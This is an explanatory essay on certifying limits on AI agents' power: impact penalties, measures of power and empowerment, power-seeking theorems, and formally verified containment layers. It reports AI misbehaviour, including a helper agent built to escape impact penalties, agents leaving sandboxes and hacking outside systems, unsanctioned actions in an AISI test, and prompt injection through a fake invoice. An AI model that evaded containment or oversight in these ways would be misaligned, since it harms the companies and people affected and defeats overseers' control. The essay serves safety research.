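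Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driving system stops acting. In a similar example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent driving on a winding road is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because if it had done nothing, the car would have crashed and spilled the coffee anyway. The payment agent has a milder version of the problem, since suppliers stop delivering if nobody pays them.

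People sometimes want an agent to undo its effects. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again before the wind knocks over a vase. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to do so, because the agent already incurred the penalty for the broken vase when it opened the door. Lindner and colleagues conclude that researchers need a new baseline that allows this kind of repair but gives the agent no reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

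### A larger test

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells live or die depending on their neighbours. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, had said that AUP and relative reachability needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

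The agent earned points for creating grey cells or removing red ones. Green cells, which stood for things the agent should leave alone, did not affect the score. Turner and colleagues trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into one number, which they used as the reward for the auxiliary goal. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps to supply the network with views, learned the attainable utilities for a million steps, and trained with the penalty for 3.9 million.

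In three tasks that involved creating cells, the damage to green cells under AUP was 28%, 39% and 63% of the damage without a penalty. In the task of removing red cells, AUP reduced the damage by only a quarter. The AUP agent scored at least as well as the unpenalized one in every task except the one where the damage fell to 63%. A cruder penalty on every changed cell protected the green cells better in two tasks, but its agents always scored lower than AUP's and usually scored nothing when new cells appeared at random.

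These results were impressive for a single auxiliary goal unrelated to green cells. But four or eight goals gave worse results, and Turner and colleagues couldn't fully explain why. The agent had to estimate its attainable utilities with another network, and a penalty based on poor estimates may not measure impact accurately. Even the best result left more than a quarter of the damage, so it supports a claim about how the agent tends to behave, not about what it can do.

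### Setting the weight

Designers have to choose λ by hand. In SafeLife, an agent trained with a final weight of 0.1 worked well, one at 0.5 was more cautious, and at higher weights the agent stopped moving. The 2019 experiments suggested the cautious approach of starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

Armstrong and Levinstein had already argued that this might be unsafe for a powerful AI. The designers might lower the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next reduction might lead to dangerous behaviour. The payment agent's behaviour also changes abruptly, switching from A to B as the weight passes 0.25. Some tasks may have no safe weight. If news alone that the AI had acted would affect economic policy or the development of AI, every useful action would have a large impact.

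Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent works. At each step, a language model proposes or receives several possible actions and scores their usefulness. Weaker models score the same actions for safety, and the penalty is the total difference between an action's safety scores and those of a cautious fallback. Software then picks the action with the best score after the penalty and updates the weight:

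$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here ℓ is the harm observed after the action (from 0 to 1), α is the acceptable average harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises after a harmful action and falls gradually after harmless ones.

They tested the method on a text adventure that labels unethical choices, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the player and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps.

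| Setting | Avoidable violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

In a separate test on 300 software tasks, the rate of harmful code also stayed close to the targets.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm approaches the target or falls below it, whatever situations the agent meets. The proof assumes that the fallback is harmless, that a high enough weight always makes the software choose it, and that someone measures the harm after each action. The guarantee takes time to become useful. With the text adventure's settings, the proven limit after 100 steps would still be 11 percentage points above the target if a weight of 1 were enough to force the fallback everywhere.

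The method keeps AUP's comparison with a baseline but replaces attainable utilities with the overseers' opinions, so it no longer measures changes in power. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is also poorly suited to rare catastrophes. If a payment agent emptied the reserves once in 10,000 payments, its failure rate would be far below a 5% target.

### Power through a helper

An agent can also escape the penalty by building another agent. Armstrong gives an example using the stepwise baseline in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A robot has an auxiliary goal of reaching a red button. It builds a helper programmed to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever suits the robot's main goal. The robot could still walk to the button as quickly as before, so neither building nor activating the helper changes the robot's attainable utility. From then on the robot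 does nothing, which never incurs a penalty, while the helper is free to act.

Simulating more steps of inaction closes part of the loophole, because the simulation then includes what the helper does while the robot stands still. This limits the helper, but less strictly than AUP limits the robot. AUP discourages the robot from gaining the *ability* to press the button early, while the helper may have that ability as long as it doesn't use it.

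An agent can use the same trick without a helper by restricting its own future actions. This lowers its penalty because AUP measures what the agent could do if it switched to an auxiliary goal. For example, if the robot disabled its ability to turn, it could walk past the button without seeming to gain any power over it.

Designers might add the helper's abilities to the robot's, but they would first have to define a helper. Armstrong illustrates the difficulty by comparing a robot programmed to roll straight ahead with a boulder that does the same because of its momentum. A ban on starting other programs wouldn't require this definition and would also restrain a satisficer, but the payment agent could still use a colleague as a helper by sending an email.

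### Ranking impact above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives low impact priority over the task. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five objectives, in order of priority: wait for approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact and do the task. The fourth adapts AUP to an agent that can't observe the full state of the world. It averages the change in *k* auxiliary utilities, *u*ᵢ, between the agent's beliefs if it does nothing, *b*, and its beliefs after acting, *b*′:

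$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|\mathbb{E}_{b}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i]\big|$$

The weights are far enough apart that no task reward can outweigh a penalized impact. If the task reward ranges from −1 to 1 and the smallest impact that matters scores 0.1, the weight on impact must be more than 20 times the weight on the task. The payment agent would then reject B even if B earned much more than 1.4. It would also reject useful work that changed an auxiliary utility, so the designers' choice of these utilities matters a lot.

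Nayebi proves that an ideal agent with these objectives is corrigible in a single round. A second theorem limits the chance of failure over many rounds when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly, but its conditions are very restrictive. The safety margin on the low-impact objective must exceed a multiple of what the agent could gain later. By the paper's definitions, this is possible only if the agent values a reward one round away at less than a ninth of an immediate one. Even at a tenth, the limit on the chance of failure grows about tenfold with each extra round.

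The low-impact objective also looks only one step ahead. In a discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi says it checks whether a step is reversible rather than estimating long-run impact. It may therefore miss delayed effects, as one-step AUP did with the off-switch. Nayebi adds that current ways of measuring impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but that measuring the impact of agents that use tools for hours will require richer data.

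### What an issuer would have to certify

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes AI safety as ensuring that an agent with the power to cause harm chooses not to. AUP tries to influence that choice. An agent that can reach the administrator's password can still take it, and the penalty only makes taking it a worse option. This is why Yudkowsky classed low impact as a hybrid of alignment and limitation.

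To certify an AUP agent, an issuer would have to show that the agent optimizes the penalized reward. A record of its training isn't enough. An agent trained in SafeLife may have learned to preserve its options, or only to avoid green patterns like those it met in training, and its behavior could look the same in either case until the patterns changed. The issuer would also need evidence that the estimates of attainable utility are accurate, that doing nothing is safe, and that the penalty's weight suits the available rewards.

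Developers could make the limit depend less on the agent's motives by moving the penalty outside the agent. In Overman and Bayati's method, ordinary software makes the final choice, so an auditor can read the rule even if the models that produce the scores are opaque. The software could also reject any action that changed the agent's power by more than a fixed amount, however large the reward. The certificate would then depend on a measure of power that the agent could not manipulate.

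## Putting a number on an agent's power

A certificate that limits an agent's power directly needs a way to measure that power, as does a rule that rejects any action changing it by more than a fixed amount. Researchers have developed two main measures, one based on the goals an agent could achieve and the other on the information its actions can carry into the future.

### Two measures

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure, POWER, is the average result an agent could get if it pursued a randomly chosen goal as well as possible:

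$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The agent's present state is *s*, and each goal *R*, drawn from the distribution 𝒟, assigns a reward to every state. The optimal value, *V*\*, is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from *s* onwards, with later rewards counting for less according to the discount rate γ. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front converts the total to an average per step. AUP penalizes changes in much the same quantity, using a small sample of goals.

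Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward for a single state. An agent that can choose between two lasting states has 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards, and one that can choose among eight has 8/9. But these values depend on the distribution of goals. If the distribution contains only a goal that rewards being switched off, an agent that is off has the highest possible POWER.

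Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, leaves goals out. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of a communication channel that runs from an agent's actions to its sensors at a later time:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} \, I(A; S' \mid s)$$

*I* is the mutual information between the action *A* and the later state *S*′, which is the average number of bits an observer would learn about the action by seeing the later state. Empowerment is the maximum of *I* over all probability distributions *p*(*a*) the agent could use to choose its actions. If the actions make no difference to the later state, empowerment is zero. If they can reliably select any of *N* distinguishable states, it is log₂ *N* bits, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains.

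Suppose the payment agent can send a payment to any of eight accounts, and each choice leaves the company's books in a different state. Its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. How much information its actions actually carry depends on how it chooses among the accounts.

| What the agent does | Information its actions carry |
|---|---|
| Uses all eight accounts equally often | 3 bits |
| Uses two accounts equally often | 1 bit |
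| Uses one account 99 times in 100 and another once | 0.08 bits |
| Always uses the same account | 0 bits |

Empowerment is 3 bits in every row because the agent could have chosen differently. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) stresses that empowerment measures only the potential flow of information, not what the agent does.

The original definition counts only effects that reach the agent's own sensors, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out. If the payment agent emailed a customer false bank details and never saw the reply, the damage would add nothing to its empowerment. An issuer would do better to measure effects on the company's accounts. Empowerment also depends on the time horizon. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which it differs between odd and even numbers of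 steps, so it never settles on one value as the horizon lengthens.

### Estimating empowerment from an agent's records

Researchers can calculate empowerment exactly in small games, but larger settings require too much computation. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) introduces EELMA, a method for estimating a related quantity, effective empowerment, for agents that work with text. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state, averaged over the states the agent visits. It uses the agent's own pattern of choices instead of the pattern that would maximize the information.

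1. The agent works on varied tasks while the researchers record what it observed, what it did and what it observed later.
2. A text-embedding model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers. Two descriptions of the same state, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", should get similar lists.
3. Two scoring functions learn to pick the true later observation out of a batch that includes observations from other runs. One receives only the starting observation, and the other also receives the action.
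4. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. If knowing the action makes the later observation much easier to recognize, the action had a large effect.

The calculation doesn't use the agent's goals or rewards. Its estimate of mutual information has an error of unknown size and is sometimes negative, which true mutual information can't be.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA in two games where they could also calculate the agent's influence by counting. In Gridworld, an agent walks around a small board and moves boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks between three rods. EELMA's estimates for individual states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the counted values. Counting fails when the same state is described in different words. When a language model rephrased the Gridworld descriptions, EELMA did much better than counting. But with rephrased Tower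 of Hanoi descriptions, its average estimate was 0.025 bits, while the true figure was 0.295. A certificate based on that estimate would have understated the agent's influence by a factor of about 12.

Song and colleagues' main hypothesis was that empowerment could serve as a proxy for general ability. They tested it in WebArena, a set of imitation websites, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all much weaker than today's best models. They compared empowerment with average reward, which was higher for quicker successes. The rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites. On the fourth, a shop, there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, but simpler measures, such as the variety of states an agent visited, reached at most 0.16.

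In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, empowerment and reward both rose with model size on airline tasks, with empowerment going from 0.59 to 0.74. On retail tasks, where all three models nearly always failed, smaller models scored higher on empowerment. They invented invalid commands, and the estimator counted the variety of error messages that resulted as influence.

Qwen also had fairly high empowerment on WebArena's imitation of Reddit, where it did badly. In 43 of 106 runs it left the test site, mostly for the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as a case where empowerment is a poor guide to ability. An issuer certifying that an agent is bounded would want the estimate to rise here, because the agent got out of its sandbox.

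The way developers set up an agent made a large difference.

| Change | Setting | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to reason step by step | Gridworld | Fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits |
| No instruction to reason step by step | Tower of Hanoi | Fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits |
| Memory of the last three steps instead of none | Tower of Hanoi | Rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits |
| GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini | Imitation Reddit | Rose from 0.42 to 0.71 bits |

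Closed models generally had higher empowerment than open-weight ones. Among the open-weight models, empowerment rose with size for Qwen2.5 but not for Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2.

In a separate experiment, agents had to find a username and password on another page before they could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. GPT-4o without memory and GPT-4o-mini with memory never logged in. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones, although the difference for usernames alone was not statistically significant. The estimator produced these scores without being given the information that logging in mattered, so a company might use it to flag moments when an agent gains access to something important.

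The method takes little compute. Training the estimator for the games took about four hours on one data-centre chip, and in WebArena the method added about 5% to the cost of running the agents. Asking a language model to judge empowerment from a written definition could not replace the estimator, because the model's answers were 10 to 25 times too high.

### Exercised and available power

Effective empowerment describes what the tested agent did, but a limit has to cover the best policy available to it. In the first row of the table, the estimate changed almost twentyfold depending on whether the agent used step-by-step reasoning, even though the board and the permitted moves, and therefore the agent's available power, stayed the same. If an issuer had tested only the version without reasoning, anyone could have invalidated the certified figure by editing the prompt.

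An agent can do great harm even with an effective empowerment of zero. Suppose the payment agent empties the reserves at 5 pm every Friday without fail. The time already determines the action, so an observer who knows the time learns nothing more about what will happen by learning the action, and the mutual information is zero.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that the information an agent's behaviour carries cannot exceed its empowerment, and calls the difference the capacity margin. An agent with *N* possible goals needs at most log₂ *N* bits to pursue them, however much more it could do. A payment agent whose only goal is to pay invoices would therefore leave most of its power unused, and no one could tell from its logs how much.

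Assuming the best possible policy can also overstate an agent's power. Turner and colleagues point out that a person could pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that they have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version of POWER based on the policies an agent knows how to find. In their example, there are five possible final states, and the rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that can find three of the states has 3/4, and one that can find all five has 5/6. So an agent's power grows as it learns, even though its surroundings stay the same.

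A certificate based on what the agent knows now could go out of date as soon as the agent learns more. An issuer could instead assume that the agent follows the best possible policy but doesn't know any secrets. If a password is one of 2⁴⁰ equally likely strings and the bank locks the account after ten wrong guesses, no guessing strategy has more than about one chance in 100 billion of succeeding. The issuer would still have to check whether the agent could find the password written down somewhere, as GPT-4o did.

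### Bits and stakes

Even an exact figure for empowerment would be a poor limit on harm. Suppose the bank lets the payment agent send any of forty suppliers a whole number of euros up to 20,000. Counting the option to do nothing, the agent has 800,001 options for a single payment, or about 19.6 bits. Letting it specify cents as well would add 6.6 bits and almost no danger. Letting it send the bank's entire reserves to one outside account would be far more dangerous, but would add only one option, or less than two millionths of a bit.

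Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a similar problem for software that assists people. One interface gives a person seven switches that are irrelevant to all four of the person's possible goals, yet it provides 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. Another lets the person achieve whichever goal they have, but provides only 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment would choose the first interface. Even in simulated environments without such distractions, rankings of states by empowerment and by attainable goals agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58.

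POWER can take stakes into account because someone has to choose the distribution of goals. Suppose that distribution contains a single goal, which gives a reward of 1 once the reserves are gone and 0 until then. When γ is near 1, POWER is close to the highest probability with which any policy could empty the reserves. That figure would be useful to certify, but the issuer would need a separate one for every harm, and so would have to list the harms, which general measures of power were supposed to make unnecessary.

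### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues defined POWER to study whether capable agents would tend to seek it. Their theorems, like Turner and Tadepalli's later one, count the ways of shuffling a goal's rewards. A state that offers a copy of all of another state's options has at least as much POWER as that state under at least half of the shuffles. Under similar conditions, actions that keep more options open are more often optimal. They also proved that agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future tend to avoid shutdown.

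The theorems don't imply that seeking POWER is always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, an action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and its alternative to 2/3, but the first action is best for a third of goals because it is a detour for the rest. The theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite environment it can fully observe. Turner and colleagues caution that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Their suggestion that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

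Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that they will, but doubts that it predicts much. Tarsney considers an agent with random preferences over final outcomes. An option gives this agent more power if it lets the agent choose from a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. If one option offers everything another does and something extra, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, as more money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Real choices are seldom this simple, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

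Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A "veto" lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A "boost" raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and gives the others 1/6 each. The table shows the agent's chance of a good outcome.

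| Agent's preferences | With a veto | With a boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good and one is bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is good and three are bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent would prefer the veto if it is easy to please and the boost if it is hard to please. Neither gives more power to every agent, so a certificate with a single overall number would hide which kind of power the agent had.

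Near-absolute power is an exception. Tarsney argues that the ability to bring about almost any outcome would appeal to agents with almost any goals, unless getting it meant giving up too much or they already expected to do very well. If AI agents instead have many rivals, as powerful people do now, the theorems predict much less about their behaviour.

Thorstad, whose Dreamland example was aimed at Turner and colleagues' theorems, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. So proving the first claim would not establish the third. Tarsney's results are compatible with this, since they concern agents with random preferences and Tarsney doesn't argue that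 real AI systems will resemble them.

### Why a limit need not settle the dispute

If no sequence of actions open to the payment agent can move more than €20,000 a day, that limit holds whether or not the agent wants power. The dispute still affects which threats the issuer should expect the limit to face. If capable agents rarely want the reserves, it mainly guards against mistakes and misuse, but if most of them do, the issuer should expect the agent to search for gaps. A certificate based on exercised power would depend on the dispute much more directly, because it would assume that an agent that hasn't used its power will continue not to use it.

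A limit on available power also has to cover power the agent could gain while the certificate is in force, for example by getting a copy of the second vault key. POWER can include such gains because the optimal value depends on everything the agent could do later, but empowerment measured over a single step can miss them.

An agent's power also depends on how other people behave. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings by speaking up, so each has absolute power over the order. Similarly, if the finance director gets used to approving whatever the payment agent suggests, the agent gains power over the reserves without any change to its software or the bank's mandate. The issuer can either assume that the director might approve anything, or require a barrier between the agent and the reserves that doesn't depend on the director's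 judgement.

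## A containment layer proved to hold

Engineers usually run software they don't fully trust in a sandbox, a restricted environment that lets a program do its work without reaching the rest of the machine or network. A sandbox for the payment agent would let it read invoices and contact the bank, and block everything else. Engineers normally test and review sandboxes rather than prove that they work. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved that one layer of the software around an agent stays within a stated limit whatever action the AI chooses, and they had a computer check the proof.

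### The layers around an agent

The payment agent's model produces only text, which has to pass through several layers of software and hardware before any money moves.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Agent framework | Turns the model's text into actions, such as paying an invoice, and carries them out |
| Process isolation | Restricts which files, programs and network connections the framework can use |
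| Operating system kernel | Enforces those restrictions and controls access to the machine |
| Hardware | Runs everything and keeps each program's memory separate |

Tools such as Docker and Firecracker provide the process isolation. Docker gives a program its own restricted view of the machine, while Firecracker runs it inside a small simulated computer. Both rely on the layers below them, so a flaw in the kernel can undo their restrictions. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let programs gain powers they weren't supposed to have. It went unnoticed for nearly a decade before researchers disclosed it in April 2026.

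Process isolation can allow or block a connection to the bank, but it can't tell a €500 payment from a €500,000 one, because both are encrypted data going to the same address. Only the framework handles them as payments, so a company that wants to limit payments on its own side has to do it there. Moon and Varshney verify this layer, which they call the containment layer because every action the agent takes should have to pass through it before affecting anything outside.

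### Treating the AI as a source of arbitrary actions

Moon and Varshney compare their method to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity if the operators lose control. The rods work even if the rest of the reactor fails. A containment layer should likewise work even if the AI inside it is trying to cause harm.

The designers fix a list of action types, such as reading a file or calling a tool, each with details for the AI to fill in. They then describe the layer in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about programs, and represent the AI as a procedure with no code inside. The proof can assume only that this procedure returns some action from the list, so it has to work for every action the procedure could return. The proof is the same whether the real AI is honest, scheming or misled by instructions hidden in an invoice.

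The designers also write a policy, Π, which defines the effects the layer may have. At each step the layer is in some state *s*, receives an action *a*, produces an event *e* and moves to a new state *s*′. The policy is a condition on all four, so it can depend on what has already happened. A daily cap, for example, would require that today's payments, including the new one, total no more than €20,000. If the agent has already paid €19,800 today and asks to pay another €500, the layer has to refuse and produce an event with no effect.

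The claim to prove is that the policy holds at every step *i* of every possible sequence of actions:

$$\forall\,(a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots)\;\;\forall i:\quad \Pi(s_i,\,a_i,\,e_i,\,s_{i+1})$$

The claim covers whole sequences, while Wang's logic is restricted to a single round of action. Although no general procedure exists for arbitrary programs, people can still prove a limit for a particular program, especially a short one.

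### The soundness theorem

Proving this directly about detailed software is hard, so Moon and Varshney describe the layer in two ways. The specification is a simple model of what the layer may do, and the operational model describes how the software works. The operational model *refines* the specification if the two start in matching states and every step the operational model can take matches a specification step with the same action. The match must also preserve safety, meaning that if the specification's step obeys the policy, so does the operational model's.

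By the soundness theorem, if the specification obeys the policy for every sequence of actions, and the operational model refines the specification, then the operational model obeys the policy whatever the source of the actions. To prove this, Moon and Varshney take any run of the operational model and build a matching run of the specification, one step at a time. Every step of the matching run is safe, so every step of the original run is too.

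For this result to extend to a running system, every effect that the agent can have on the outside world must go through the layer and appear as an event in the model. Moon and Varshney call this further condition effect exclusivity. If the payment agent could also reach the bank through a forgotten test connection, the theorem would not cover payments made that way.

An auditor who accepts the proof still has to trust several things:

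- the policy itself
- the correspondence between events in the two models
- effect exclusivity
- Dafny's proof checker and its compiler, which turns the verified code into Python
- a small piece of code that converts the model's raw output into one of the listed actions

This list doesn't include the AI, its training or its prompts. Dafny will reject a faulty proof, but it can't detect an effect that bypasses the layer or a policy that omits something the designers care about.

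### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that runs an agent as a series of linked steps. Their version had four types of action. The policy let the agent read files only in a set workspace, call only listed tools, and take a limited number of steps. As far as they know, nobody had proved such a result for an agent framework before.

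Writing specifications and proofs by hand is slow, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 explore the code and Claude Opus 4.7 write most of the formal material. It may sound circular to have one AI write the proof that contains another, but Dafny checks the proof regardless of who wrote it. A greater danger is that the AI will write a specification so weak that proving it is worthless. To guard against this, Moon and Varshney hid PocketFlow's code from the model while it wrote the safety property, so that it couldn't simply describe whatever the code already did. Each specification and proof then had to pass three checks:

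- Dafny can read the material and finds no type errors within 30 seconds.
- The proof fails if its content is stripped out.
- The proof fails if another plausible-looking version introduces an error.

Moon and Varshney ran the process four times, on one agent that reads files and another that retrieves documents to answer questions. Every run passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Verifying each path through an agent's steps took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and letting the model see the code increased token use by 25% to 56%. Moon and Varshney also sent the finished Python program both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

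However, one of the proofs was partly empty. The second agent had to ask permission to read documents, but the template for the safety property had a field for tool calls and none for documents. When the model had access to the code, it identified the mismatch and left the tool-call field blank. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the allowed list was then true only because no calls were recorded, so proving it did not show that the agent asked permission before reading documents.

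When the model couldn't see the code, it treated reading a document as a kind of tool call, and the rule had some effect. Both versions passed all three checks. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each part of a safety property applies to something that can happen. Until a pipeline includes this check, an issuer would need a person to compare the policy with the agent's real abilities, which is manageable for four types of action but much harder for hundreds.

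### An agent that can write to one folder

The rule for writing files closely resembles PocketFlow's rule for reading them. Suppose the payment agent can write files only in the folder /payments/reports. The layer writes a file if the requested path begins with the folder's path, and otherwise does nothing. Dafny checks that the limit holds before the agent has done anything and that no single step can break it, so no sequence of steps can break it, however long.

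| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| A fake invoice tricks the agent into requesting a change to the bank settings | The layer refuses, as proved |
| The agent tries a million forbidden paths | The layer refuses each time, as proved |
| The agent writes to a folder called /payments/reports-old | The proof holds, but the policy is wrong |
| The agent has another tool that can run any program | The program can write anywhere, because its effects bypass the layer |
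| A kernel flaw gives the agent control of the machine | The proof doesn't apply |
| The agent writes a false list of payments in the permitted folder, and other software pays everyone on it | The proof holds, but the company loses money |

The mistake with /payments/reports-old is easy to make. The rule proved in PocketFlow is that every recorded path starts with the workspace's path, which describes the path's text rather than the file's location. The payment agent's designers could fix their version by adding a slash to the end of the folder's path, but Dafny would accept the proof with or without the slash.

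The false list of payments is a different problem, because the agent only writes a file, which it has permission to do, and another program turns the file into payments. An issuer who certified "writes only to /payments/reports" would have bounded the wrong quantity, as with the text-only oracle. To limit the money that leaves the company, the layer would also have to control the program that reads the file.

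### Is the guarantee independent of alignment?

Moon and Varshney describe their guarantee as independent of alignment. This is true of the theorem, since the proof never uses the AI's goals. This independence is an advantage over most of the limits considered so far, because a company could replace the payment agent's model every week without proving anything new about the layer.

Even if the containment layer holds, an agent may find a way around it. An agent that wants the reserves has a reason to look for one, and a more capable agent is more likely to succeed. The chance of a breach therefore depends on the agent's goals and abilities, even though the theorem doesn't. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got online from a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access and hacked Hugging Face, a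 repository of AI models.

Moon and Varshney recommend combining a verified layer with an ordinary sandbox to guard against this. They also argue that engineers can find and repair the remaining gaps, so security depends on the effort put into the layer and not on the AI's capability. That argument is reasonable for a framework of 100 lines but more doubtful for the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines and where Copy Fail went undetected for years. Engineers have verified a much smaller kernel, seL4, but as Moon and Varshney note, that proof doesn't cover hardware faults.

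They rank safety methods by the range of situations each guarantee covers. Tests cover the inputs someone tried, alignment training covers at best a typical range of inputs, and containment verification covers every possible action. But the ranking doesn't account for how much of the system each guarantee covers. They also write that containment verification is the only method on their list whose conditions have a formal proof, but they assume one of those conditions, effect exclusivity.

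The unproved parts would determine a certificate's confidence level. The payment agent's certificate requires the chance of a breach in six months to be below 1 in 10,000. If the auditor thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent will get around the layer in that time, no proof about the layer can justify the certificate. The auditor would also have to revise that estimate whenever the company installed a more capable model, so the certificate would still expire even if the proof remained valid.

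The guarantee also depends on how narrow each listed action is. Many coding agents have an action that runs any command a user could type. A policy for that action can do little more than confirm that the agent ran a command, and Moon and Varshney acknowledge that such a broad action makes the guarantee weak. The payment agent suits their method better, because its designers can replace a general connection to the bank with a single action that pays a listed supplier. Moon and Varshney leave it to future work to show that the method can handle dozens of action types.

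### When the policy allows too much

A containment layer can enforce its policy perfectly and still permit serious harm. In July 2026, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it says none escaped the sandbox. A proof that the agents could affect the outside world only through that connection could have been correct throughout. AISI found no resulting harm, which it credits partly to human vigilance and not to a technical barrier. It now plans to restrict internet access more finely and monitor tests as they run.

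The limit may also depend on systems that belong to other people. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) gives the government's account that an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that researchers question whether the agent needed to hack anything. If a policy lets an agent read whatever is openly available online, it keeps the agent out of private files only when their owners have secured them. An issuer can't audit the entire internet, but could certify an agent that may visit only a short list of sites.

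### Permitted text that people act on

The effects an agent has by influencing people are the hardest to limit. A containment layer can restrict the recipients, length and number of the payment agent's emails, but it can't determine whether an email to the finance director is honest. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their method because these depend on what the words mean, not on which action the agent takes.

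A company could also limit what the payment agent can write. The agent might choose from twelve standard messages, such as "this invoice does not match the order", and fill in an invoice number. An auditor could read all twelve and consider what the director might do after receiving each one. The agent could still send a false message, but it couldn't invent a story about an urgent transfer. This would work well for routine office tasks but would be useless for an AI that people consult because they don't already know the answer.

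An older proposal allows free text but is designed to remove the AI's reason to misuse it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a boxed myopic agent, a kind of oracle that maximizes only its reward in the current session.

1. A human operator enters a sealed room that contains the computer, and the door locks.
2. The operator types a request. The AI replies on a screen, and the operator gives each reply a reward between 0 and 1.
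3. If the operator presses the button to leave, the session ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward.
4. The operator leaves and may act on what the AI wrote. A new session begins only when an operator starts one and the door locks again.

While the session lasts, the AI can't affect anything outside the room. Once the operator leaves, the AI can affect the world through what the operator does, but its rewards for that session are already fixed. An AI that optimizes only for those rewards therefore gains nothing by persuading the operator to do something outside. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious. It may still have an incentive to gain power inside the room, for instance over the operator who sets the rewards.

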